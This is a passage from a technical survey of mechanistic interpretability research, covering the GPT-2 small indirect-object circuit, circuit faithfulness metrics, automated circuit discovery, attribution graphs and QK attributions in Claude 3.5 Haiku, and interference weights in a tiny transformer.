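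| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | From the last word to the second "John" | Carry the signal to the last position and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | From the last word to "Mary" | Copy the name into the prediction |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | From the last word to "Mary" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Varies | Replace the name movers when a researcher removes them |

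Three of these heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, fit their classes only loosely because they also attend to other words. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name movers hedge the model's predictions, reducing its loss when it makes confident mistakes.

The S-inhibition heads tell the name movers which name to avoid. To find out how, the researchers replaced the output of these heads with their output on altered prompts, which changed either the repeated name or the place where it first occurred. The results fit a simple formula, with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

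logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

Here "position" is 1 when the position signal is the original one and −1 when it points to the other name. "Token" is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. The position signal is probably relative, since adding words at the start of the prompt did not change the logit difference.

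### What the weights showed

Wang and colleagues used weights mainly to test whether name movers copy names. They took the residual stream vector at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding matrix, and checked whether the name was among the five highest logits. For each name mover, the name was in the top five in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with under 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, the rate was 98% when the sign of the OV matrix was reversed.

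This resembles the copying test that Elhage and colleagues applied to attention-only models, except that the input to the matrix is a recorded activation. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP layer changes each token's vector before it reaches any later head, and removing that layer reverses the sign of the logit difference. A table built from the embeddings alone would omit this change.

The test also doesn't show why a name mover attends to "Mary". It does so because the S-inhibition heads change its query, which the researchers needed path patching to discover. When they patched the path from the four S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

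They reported skipping several weight checks for lack of time. They did not multiply the duplicate-token heads' QK matrices by the token embeddings to see whether the heads respond to matching tokens, or check that the OV matrices copy position information. They also did not repeat Elhage and colleagues' weight-based analysis of induction heads. Instead, they ran the model on repeated sequences of random tokens, where most of the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads behaved as their names suggest.

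Those checks would have confirmed parts of the circuit but could hardly have found it. One reason is that the paths between heads run through the MLP layers, where path expansion breaks down. Removing any single MLP layer after the first makes little difference, but removing all of them together brings the logit difference down to −1.1, so the model prefers "John". Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers intact in the circuit and did not work out what they contribute.

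A head's role also depends on context. In the two-layer models, induction heads copied a token, but in this task the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John". An OV matrix that copies tokens would not have suggested this second use, and the researchers did not find out how it works.

The backup name movers are the most awkward case, because they make the name movers look unimportant to anyone who tests them by removal. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. Other heads that had affected the logits only slightly now supplied most of the answer, and head 10.7, normally a negative name mover, began to help. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers even before the removal, while the others attend to both names or favour "John". The researchers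 guessed that the cause is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but they left both the cause and the mechanism open.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues set three tests for the circuit. The first, faithfulness, compares the full model with a version that keeps the circuit's heads and mean-ablates the others. The ablated version's logit difference was 0.46 lower than the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the full value.

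A circuit can pass this test and still leave out heads that the model uses. If two separate groups of heads can each do the task, either group alone is faithful. The completeness test therefore removes the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model and compares the results, which should be close for every possible set. There are too many sets to try them all. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search that added heads one at a time to widen the gap found sets where it reached 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, which made it hard to tell what the circuit was missing.

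To pass the minimality test, a head must affect the circuit's logit difference when some set of other heads is removed. With all four S-inhibition heads removed, the logit difference was 0.24, and restoring head 8.10 alone raised it to 1.01. Every head passed, though some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference.

A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup name movers, scored about as well on faithfulness. Random removals quickly showed that it was incomplete, but under the targeted search it and the larger circuit did about equally badly. The 87% faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that the researchers found the whole circuit.

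The researchers also used the circuit to predict that if the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause raised the share of prompts on which the model preferred "John" from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding an extra mention of "John" instead lowered it to 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

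### How much the score depends on the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, called the indirect-object circuit the most studied circuit in any language model. They measured its faithfulness again with several methods, and the scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. Removing connections between heads, instead of whole heads, raised the score substantially. Ablating at every token position, instead of only where the circuit leaves a head out, lowered it. The closest match to the original hypothesis was to remove individual connections at the positions named in the circuit. This gave a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured "Mary" more strongly than the full model did.

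Even the order of averaging changes the result. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Taking a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Miller and colleagues also found a wide spread between prompts, with some extreme outliers, and concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual examples.

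Part of this sensitivity is unavoidable, because the ablation helps define the task. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so that its correct circuit is known. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are x. One connection supplies only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing its value with zeros breaks the model, but replacing it with the value from another input changes nothing, so whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation method. Similarly, mean ablation retains the information that a name should come next, so the 26-head circuit accounts for how GPT-2 small chooses between two names but not for why it predicts a name at all.

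The other main objection is that all the evidence comes from sentences of one narrow form. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) observes that researchers had rarely tested circuits outside the prompt format in which they found them, and that the few such tests were limited.

 In that paper, the new test prompts repeat the indirect object as well as the subject.

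GPT-2 small is also less reliable at the task than 99.3% suggests, because that figure only compares two names. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) used its own prompts and found that the model's most likely next word was right 92% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% for another run. Faithfulness scores also reveal little about the model's mistakes. The model chose the wrong one of the two names on 640 of the 60,000 prompts in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), so a circuit that was always right would agree with the model on about 99% of these prompts and explain none of its errors.

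### Whether the circuit recurs

The circuit would matter more if other models solved the task the same way. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for it in Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many points in training. In models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they found name movers that depend on S-inhibition heads, which depend on induction or duplicate-token heads. The heads that fill these roles can change during training. One name mover in the smallest of these models stopped copying names partway through, while the model's performance held steady.

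Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step's effect came from the expected heads. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, so other heads also contributed. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, and the heads corresponding to GPT-2's negative name movers helped in Pythia by lowering the wrong name's score. Tigges and colleagues caution that they studied only one family of models and simple tasks.

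Evidence from another task suggests this caution is justified. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two numbers is larger. The Qwen models they tested relied on one or two heads in the middle or later layers. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models answered just as accurately, but the relevant information appeared earlier and was spread over more components.

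*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that most components of the indirect-object circuit are also used when a model has to name the colour of an object described earlier in the prompt. This partly answers the complaint about narrow templates, since the heads are not specific to sentences about giving. It does not show that the published circuit is complete for either task.

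### Automatic circuit discovery

Wang and colleagues chose each experiment by hand. ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, automates the search. It starts at the output, patches each connection in turn and drops the connection if the output changes little. This takes at least one run of the model per connection, which is slow for large models. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects from a few runs. It multiplies the difference between a component's activations on the two prompts by the gradient of the score with respect to that activation. The estimate can be poor when the effect is far from linear, so a refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

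Mueller and colleagues built a benchmark to compare such methods. It scores circuits of many sizes, where 0 means no better than a model with everything ablated and 1 means the same logit difference as the full model. It then plots the scores against circuit size and measures the area between that curve and 1, so lower is better. The table gives results for indirect object identification.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
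|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection exactly | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Exact patching did badly on the Qwen model, possibly because it takes so much computation that the researchers had to use fewer examples. It also tests connections one at a time, while a circuit leaves out many at once. When a model has backup heads, for example, removing one head may do no harm until its substitutes are removed too.

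In a competition on the same benchmark, three teams submitted eight methods. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that two strategies worked well: combining scores from several methods, and discarding connections whose effect changes sign between samples of prompts. The gains were uneven. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1, the method that discarded unstable connections scored 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching.

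More than one circuit can score well here. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that EAP-IG finds significantly different circuits when researchers draw new prompts from the same set. It also reports that different indirect-object templates activate distinct circuits, so a single circuit for all 15 templates may blend several. The approximation in EAP-IG is not the only cause of variation, since *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that importance scores vary between prompts in GPT-2 small even with exact interventions. Averaging over a limited sample and applying a cutoff then turns small fluctuations into different circuits. However, the paper's measures count every connection equally and could miss a stable core.

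The researcher's choices also add to the variation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that ACDC's result depends on its threshold, its metric and the order in which it visits connections, and that backup heads make it doubtful whether a unique circuit exists. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied defensible choices of this kind on one model and one task, and measured how much the resulting circuits differed. Their difference score was 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size, so discovery finds real structure, but the circuit it returns varies considerably with these choices.

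Several groups have looked for the parts of a circuit that persist despite this variation. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit stays the same when a limited number of examples change. *CIRCUS* (2026) repeats the search under many settings and separates connections that nearly always appear from those that appear only sometimes, though the frequencies depend on the settings included. Both approaches can make a list of connections more reliable, but they don't explain what a connection computes. For the name movers, finding that out required the OV matrix.

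## Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku: explaining attention one prompt at a time

Wang and colleagues built their circuit from whole heads, but a head that copies names in one kind of sentence may do something else in another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds circuits from learned features instead. The researchers developed the method on a small 18-layer model and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, their employer. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on one prompt with an arrow for each direct effect of one feature on another.

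### Building a graph for one prompt

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder approximates one MLP layer, while each feature of a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Models often strengthen the same piece of information over several layers, and a single cross-layer feature can represent the whole sequence. The average path through a graph had 2.3 steps with cross-layer features and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. However, the cross-layer transcoder may reach the same result as the model through different steps.

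When the largest transcoder replaced the MLP layers of the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. That is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt, which adds back the transcoder's error at each layer and position. It also fixes the attention patterns and layer normalisation scaling factors at their values from the real run. Its output on that prompt is identical to the real model's only because the researchers built it to match, so this does not show that the two models work in the same way.

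Freezing these quantities makes every path between two features linear, so the effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is a simple product:

edge from s to t = a_s × w_st

Here a_s is the activation of s, and w_st is the sum over every route from s to t through the residual stream and the heads' OV matrices. A feature's input is the sum of the edges into it, including edges from "error nodes", which stand for the corrections added back.

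About a hundred features are active at each token, and the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. The researchers prune the graph, which typically removes 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour, and then group similar features by hand. To check a graph, they suppress some of its features in the real model and see whether later features and the output change as expected. They keep the attention patterns fixed in these tests too.

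Ameisen and colleagues give the model a prompt that asks for the acronym of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group" and already supplies the N. The model continues with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote that word's first letter. "National" has almost no influence. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph leaves out.

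### What frozen attention hides

Ameisen and colleagues say this omission makes the graphs "essentially useless" on many other prompts. Their simplest example is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output. It shows that the model predicted "Sally" because the word occurred before, but not why the heads attended to that word instead of another. Elhage and colleagues had explained this step in a two-layer model from its weights, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their own result might be seen as a kind of regression.

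The same difficulty arose with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The model chose B, the option with 1945. The graph traced this answer back to the letter B in the question, but did not show how the model chose which option to attend to, which was the interesting part of the computation.

Researchers still often accept this gap to keep the calculation simple. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) builds its graphs with frozen attention, and notes that the edges are exact for the prompt but omit a feature's influence on attention patterns.

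### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of the gap four months later. Their method, QK attribution, uses the fact that an attention score, before the softmax, is bilinear in the two residual stream vectors. They train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, so each vector becomes a sum of features, a constant bias and an error. If f_m is the direction of feature m, a_m its activation at the query position i and c_m its activation at the key position j, then

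x_i = Σ_m a_m f_m + bias + error

x_j = Σ_n c_n f_n + bias + error

score = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j = Σ_m Σ_n a_m c_n (f_mᵀ W_QK f_n) + terms with a bias or an error

Each term in the double sum pairs one query feature with one key feature. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) also writes out the bias terms. One of them pairs the query-side bias with a key feature and describes how strongly a head favours that feature regardless of the current token.

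As a made-up example, suppose a head computes its score from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". At the query position, the feature "title before a name" has activation 2 and "sad mood" has activation 1. At the key position, "name of an aunt or uncle" has activation 3 and "first name" has activation 2.

| Query feature | Key feature | Product of activations | QK weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
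| Title before a name | Name of an aunt or uncle | 6 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Title before a name | First name | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Sad mood | Name of an aunt or uncle | 3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Sad mood | First name | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The four contributions add up to 5.9. If the bias and error terms add 0.1, the score is 6. If the start marker, with a score of 3, is the only other token with a sizable score, "Sally" gets 95% of the attention. We can also predict from the table that removing "name of an aunt or uncle" would lower the score for "Sally" by 4.8 − 0.3 = 4.5, to 1.5, and its share of the attention to 18%.

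The QK weights in the fourth column are the same for every prompt, but the activations differ between prompts. A hundred active features on each side would give 10,000 pairs, so the researchers sort the pairs by size and examine the largest.

### Head loadings

An attention layer has many heads, and explaining the scores of a head that contributed nothing would be wasted effort. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate how much of each edge passed through each head, which they call the head loading:

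loading of head h = a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × A^h_ts

The source feature has activation a_s and direction v_s, and the target feature has activation a_t and direction v_t. O_h V_h is the head's OV matrix, and A^h_ts is the share of the target position's attention that goes to the source position. Suppose the source has activation 3 and the target 2. A head with an OV weight of 0.5 and an attention share of 0.95 has a loading of 3 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 2.85. Another head has a larger OV weight of 0.8 but an attention share of only 0.05, so its loading is 0.24. The first head accounts for 92% of their combined loading, so its QK attributions are the ones to read.

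The formula works only if the edge crosses a single attention layer. In a transcoder graph, an edge can span many layers, and at each one information can either pass through a head or stay in the residual stream. With 12 heads in each layer, there are 13 routes across one layer, about 371,000 across five and 138 billion across ten. Routes that pass through heads can also go through different tokens on the way.

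Features at every layer solve this problem. Kamath and colleagues draw edges only between features in adjacent layers, so no edge passes through a chain of heads, though several heads can still contribute to the same edge. Each edge is the sum of three parts, which pass through the heads, through the MLP layer and directly along the residual stream. The researchers had tried two alternatives that model the outputs of the attention layers, but errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

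### Aunt Sally and other forms of induction

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carried the edges from "Sally" to the prediction. Their QK attributions suggested that they combine two heuristics, attending to any name and attending to the name of an aunt or uncle. Another set of heads had already marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle. These heads attended from "Sally" back to "Aunt" because "first name" features on the query side matched features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side.

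This is the two-step induction circuit of the two-layer models, except that the match is less literal. The attribution for the first step depends on the words being a title and a name, although Kamath and colleagues did not study how much it also depends on position.

To test the explanation, the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from only the keys of selected heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. This supports the claim that the feature directs the heads' attention, because the researchers did not change the information moved by the OV circuits. They think they had to steer so many heads because later heads took over when others stopped attending, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed to steer fewer than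 half as many.

A head can also use several matches at once. On a version of the prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue", query-side features for "Mary" interacted with key-side features for "token after Mary". Query-side and key-side features for "name of an aunt or uncle" also interacted. The cross terms were weak, so the score was the sum of the two matches. Kamath and colleagues warn that even this account is a "dramatic oversimplification", because other pairs contributed too.

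A later article about a tool for exploring attention heads, *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), describes an even looser form of matching in Haiku 3.5, by a head that works on rhymes. From "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream". The main pair in its QK attribution is a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit copies the line break, just as an ordinary induction head would.

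### Opposites and multiple choice

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand". In the original graph, features for "small" led to features for "large", and the researchers had guessed that some heads invert meanings. Head loadings confirmed that a limited set of heads does this. Suppressing "opposite" features on the query side of these heads made the model much less likely to answer "grand", and it began to predict "petit" and synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. The OV circuits turn "small" features into "large" features, and the query features influence whether the heads apply this change.

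For the multiple-choice question, the important pair was a query feature for being about to answer such a question and a "correct answer" key feature, which is active on the tokens of the 1945 option. The query-side bias also gave the heads a general tendency to attend to correct answers, which became stronger when the context called for a choice. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B, and then also injected them into option A or option C. This steering changed the model's answer, which they take as confirmation of the mechanism.

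The "correct answer" features seemed to come from features for 1945 as the end of the war and from features for the war's end in the question. The remaining edges from other tokens came from error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model recognised the right year.

Others doubt that a "correct answer" feature is the main mechanism for multiple choice. The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that models cannot always rely on one, since some questions make it impossible to mark the correct option on its own tokens. This would happen if a prompt listed the options before the question, because the attention mask prevents earlier tokens from using later ones. The post also measured the direct effects of attention heads and found signs of a similar mechanism in questions where such a feature could work and questions where it could not.

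*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) splits the task into two stages, in which the model first selects the winning content and then links it to its letter. Kamath and colleagues started from the hypothesis that the link comes earlier, with the letter copied onto the option's content before the heads choose. The intervention on "correct answer" features is compatible with either order, since it acts on the choice and not on how the letter reaches the output.

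Luger and colleagues looked at the answer-selection head on a broad sample of text, and none of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. In sentiment classification and in dialogues between two speakers, the head matched content the model had marked as relevant with a query feature that is active when the model is about to produce that content. These cases involved different features, and the multiple-choice query feature never activated together with the sentiment key feature. But the head's key weights mapped the "correct answer" feature close to other features for relevant content, even though these features point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream. The researchers' best guess is that the head has one general function, but they are not fully convinced.

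### Heads that check an answer

A pair of yes-or-no questions shows why an attribution graph needs head loadings. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues traced "Yes" back to a feature for plausible properties and "No" back to a feature for discordant statements. Both features received their input from much the same generic noun and "banana" features on the "banana" token, so the source features didn't explain why the answers differed.

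Two sets of heads, which the researchers call concordance heads and discordance heads, carried the edges. A yellow feature on the query side and a banana feature on the key side raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, and a red feature did the reverse. The model seemed to check directly whether the colour suited the fruit, without first working out that bananas are yellow and then comparing the colours.

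Adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one on the query side reduced the concordance heads' attention, increased the discordance heads' attention, and changed the answer to "No". Changing the output of a single head of either kind could also change the answer to "No". Turning "No" into "Yes" took stronger steering, perhaps because several checks must all succeed before the model accepts a statement.

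The same heads seem to check arithmetic. For "18+5=23?", a query feature for numbers separated by 5 interacted with the 5 in the question. Replacing the 5 with a 6 reversed the signs of the contributions. The weights themselves also support this reading, since the eigenvalues of W_QK skew positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues still call their account preliminary because they do not know which other properties the heads can check.

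### Features spread over several heads

All these readings follow individual heads, but a head is a poor unit of analysis if models use attention superposition, spreading one behaviour over several heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a toy model trained to reproduce the combined output of five random attention features, each with its own attention pattern and OV circuit, using only two heads. The model learned to mix the five features into the two heads, in an arrangement like the one earlier toy models use to pack features into too few neurons. It did this when the OV circuits were sparse, but generally not when they were dense.

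In real models, the evidence comes from how few active features can reproduce attention outputs accurately. Jermyn and colleagues trained multitoken transcoders on an 18-layer model. These predict an attention layer's output using features that can each mix the attention patterns of the layer's heads. When the researchers limited every feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features looked less coherent. They also found that a sparse autoencoder trained on the heads of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders, which suggests that some attention features extend across layers.

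This evidence is indirect and does not identify any behaviour that the model clearly splits in this way. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they still had no confirmed example in a real language model. They also explain that a head can perform several unrelated functions without this kind of splitting. A neuron writes in only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart, whereas a head can write the outputs of different behaviours in different directions. One head in Haiku 3.5 links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, links the pieces of long words, and attends from one line break to the previous one. These behaviours form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs.

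Kamath and colleagues had to steer a large number of heads, but this does not show that the model spread the original behaviour over all of them, because part of that number comes from heads that take over for others. Training can also change the number. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. Across ten attribution graphs, accounting for 90% of the attention's contribution took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in the original model. These graphs are easier to read, but they describe the retrained model.

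### Replacing the attention layer

If attention heads are the wrong unit of analysis, researchers could train a replacement layer with better units, as they do with transcoders for MLP layers. Jermyn and colleagues tried this with an attention layer that had many more heads than the original. They trained it to give the same outputs while keeping each head simple, hoping that each one would implement a single behaviour.

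Deciding what counts as simple is harder for a head than for a neuron. Independent skip-trigrams should go into separate heads, but a copying head should stay whole, although it can match many tokens and move many kinds of information. The researchers worked out a penalty that favours both outcomes:

penalty for one head = (size of W_QK × size of W_OV)^β, with β between 1/2 and 1

Size here means the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's strengths along its independent directions. If every direction has strength 1, the norm equals the number of directions. The table compares the two choices for β = 0.75.

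| Behaviour | Kept in one head | Split into heads with one direction each |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate skip-trigrams | (4 × 4)^0.75 = 8 | 4 heads, total penalty 4 |
| Copying with four directions for matching and four for content | (4 × 4)^0.75 = 8 | 16 heads, total penalty 16 |

Splitting is less of a drawback for the skip-trigrams than for copying, where each small head would handle only one of the 16 combinations of match and content.

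The trained layers contained heads for specific skip-trigrams and heads that appeared to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues thought poor optimisation was the most likely reason. Large numbers of heads were hard to train efficiently, and the researchers had no clear measure for choosing among the many possible designs. They moved on to simpler experiments but still expected that the approach could work.

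One of these experiments, QK diagonalization, tried to learn query and key features in matched pairs, so that researchers would need to consider only one partner per feature. About a thousand induction features made nearly all of the contribution, however many features the researchers added, and the simplest version did not reproduce the real attention patterns well with a reasonable number of active features. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, also look for matched parts of queries and keys. They split the space in which a head compares the two into a few low-dimensional components, and the head's score is high when query and key features align in one of them.

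OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, has since built a publicly available replacement for attention layers. *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, a page on the interpretability website Neuronpedia, offers graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B that include learned attention features as nodes beside the transcoder features. For each attention node, a reader can list the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to its attention. One weakness of this design, according to Luger and colleagues, is that each attention feature writes in a single direction, so a behaviour like copying, which moves many kinds of information, is split across many features.

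### What the attributions leave out

QK attributions explain a position's score but not its share of attention, which also depends on the scores of other positions. If the competing position in the worked example scored 8 instead of 3, the table of feature pairs for "Sally" would be the same, but the share of attention on "Sally" would drop from 95% to 12%. Kamath and colleagues can compute the attributions for every position, including negative contributions, but must look through them by hand to find which competing position affected the share. Luger and colleagues add that a head could implement a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by giving A higher scores. Studying one pair of positions at a time would not reveal this rule.

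The feature pairs also leave out position. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which change the queries and keys according to their place in the text, so part of the attention score does not come from the residual stream. If a text mentioned several aunts, the heads would probably attend most to the most recent one, and the feature pairs would not explain why. Kamath and colleagues expect that the method can be extended to such models, but they did not study position in their examples.

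Using features at every layer also has a drawback. A transcoder feature bridges an MLP layer's nonlinearity, which keeps its edges linear. Between sparse autoencoder features, an edge through an MLP layer is a gradient, which may be accurate only near the activations of that prompt. The gradient of a boundary detector on one image has the same limitation.

Studying a head on many prompts does not necessarily reveal the general rule it follows. For the head that links the tokens of years, every attribution that Luger and colleagues examined paired a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the three digits that followed. The model splits all years from 1000 to 1999 into tokens this way, which suggested that the head covers all of them. But when they varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a cut-off that neither the attributions nor the attention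 patterns had revealed.

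## Reading the weights of ordinary language models without a prompt

The weights behind an attribution graph, unlike the activations, do not depend on the prompt, at least on paths that stay at one token position. A table of these weights would describe a model's behaviour on all text, as InceptionV1's kernels describe its behaviour on all images. Ameisen and colleagues nevertheless drew their graphs one prompt at a time, mainly to avoid the useless virtual weights that superposition creates, according to *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025). Olah, Turner and Conerly call these interference weights and suspect they are the main obstacle to describing circuits for a whole model.

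### Virtual weights between features

A transcoder feature has two vectors. The encoder vector e determines which residual stream vectors activate the feature, and the decoder vector d is what an active feature adds to the residual stream. For a feature s in one layer and a feature t in a later layer, at the same token,

virtual weight from s to t = d_s · e_t

Multiplied by the activation of s, it gives the direct effect of s on t, up to the rescaling in layer normalisation.

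A small example shows how sharing the residual stream creates interference weights. Five features share two dimensions, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart like the points of a pentagon, and the next layer only has to copy each feature. The virtual weight between two features is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a feature and its own copy, 0.31 for neighbours, and −0.81 for features two places apart. The next layer adds a bias of −0.35 and applies a ReLU.

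| Active features | Sums for copies 1 to 5 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.65, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.27, 0, 0, 0 |

When feature 1 is active alone, the bias and the ReLU remove the interference. When features 1 and 3 are active together, the layer wrongly outputs feature 2 and neither of the active features. If features 1 and 3 never occur together in real text, this mistake doesn't increase the training loss, so training doesn't push the weight of −0.81 between them toward zero. A person reading the weights would see a strong inhibitory connection and might invent a reason for it.

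Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between the model's weights and the ideal weights it would have if every feature had its own dimension. The second is based on whether removing a weight raises the model's error. In their toy models, two training runs from different random starts produced similar useful weights but different interference weights. In a more realistic version, useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, as they had in an earlier study of a real one-layer language model, so ignoring small weights would not separate the two.

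### An interference weight in a trained model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* demonstrates the problem in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights and no layer normalisation, so every product of matrices along a path is exact. Multiplying out all the connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and next-token logits gave about 331 million virtual weights.

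One of the model's tasks is to complete capitalised words such as ACETYLCHOLINE, where the token "E" follows "IN". But on the direct path from "IN" to the logits, the largest virtual weight raises the logit of "utions". Since "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, this weight can only make predictions worse. It does little harm because other paths lower the logit of "utions" whenever "IN" appears.

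To find such weights, the researchers measured each weight's effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much the predicted probabilities would change without the weight, averaged over about 537 million tokens of text. Helpfulness is how much the model's error rises when they remove it. The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moved "E" up to second place, behind "T", which does follow "IN" more often.

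Large weights are sometimes informative. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest output weights raise the logits of the Chinese full stop and fragments of Chinese characters. Another feature fires on line breaks in computer code, and its weights are much harder to read. Its largest positive input weights don't show how it works, because they come from positions in the text, and position information arriving through the attention heads almost cancels them. The weight from the line-break token itself is small. The informative weights are the strongly negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Attention sends similar signals to line breaks and other whitespace, and the negative weights keep the feature from firing on the other whitespace.

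Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect raised the model's error by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead did far more harm. Even after the 85% removal, about 50 million of the 331 million virtual weights remain, while the original model had 2.9 million weights. The researchers estimate that 2.4% of the virtual weights, about 8 million, would account for 90% of the total helpfulness. They conclude that filtering out interference alone will not make this model readable, and that progress depends on finding better units than its tokens and features.

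Measuring helpfulness for every weight takes too much computation even in this model. For larger models, Ameisen and colleagues adjust each virtual weight by how strongly its two features act together on real text, and call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights joined features that never fired together across millions of tokens, and such an adjustment can reduce these weights. However, the adjusted weights often differ substantially from the originals and depend on the text used. Every score except the raw size of the weight therefore needs data. A large virtual weight can have almost no influence, whereas in InceptionV1 an expanded weight near zero could hide a strong influence.

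### WeightLens: describing a feature from its connections

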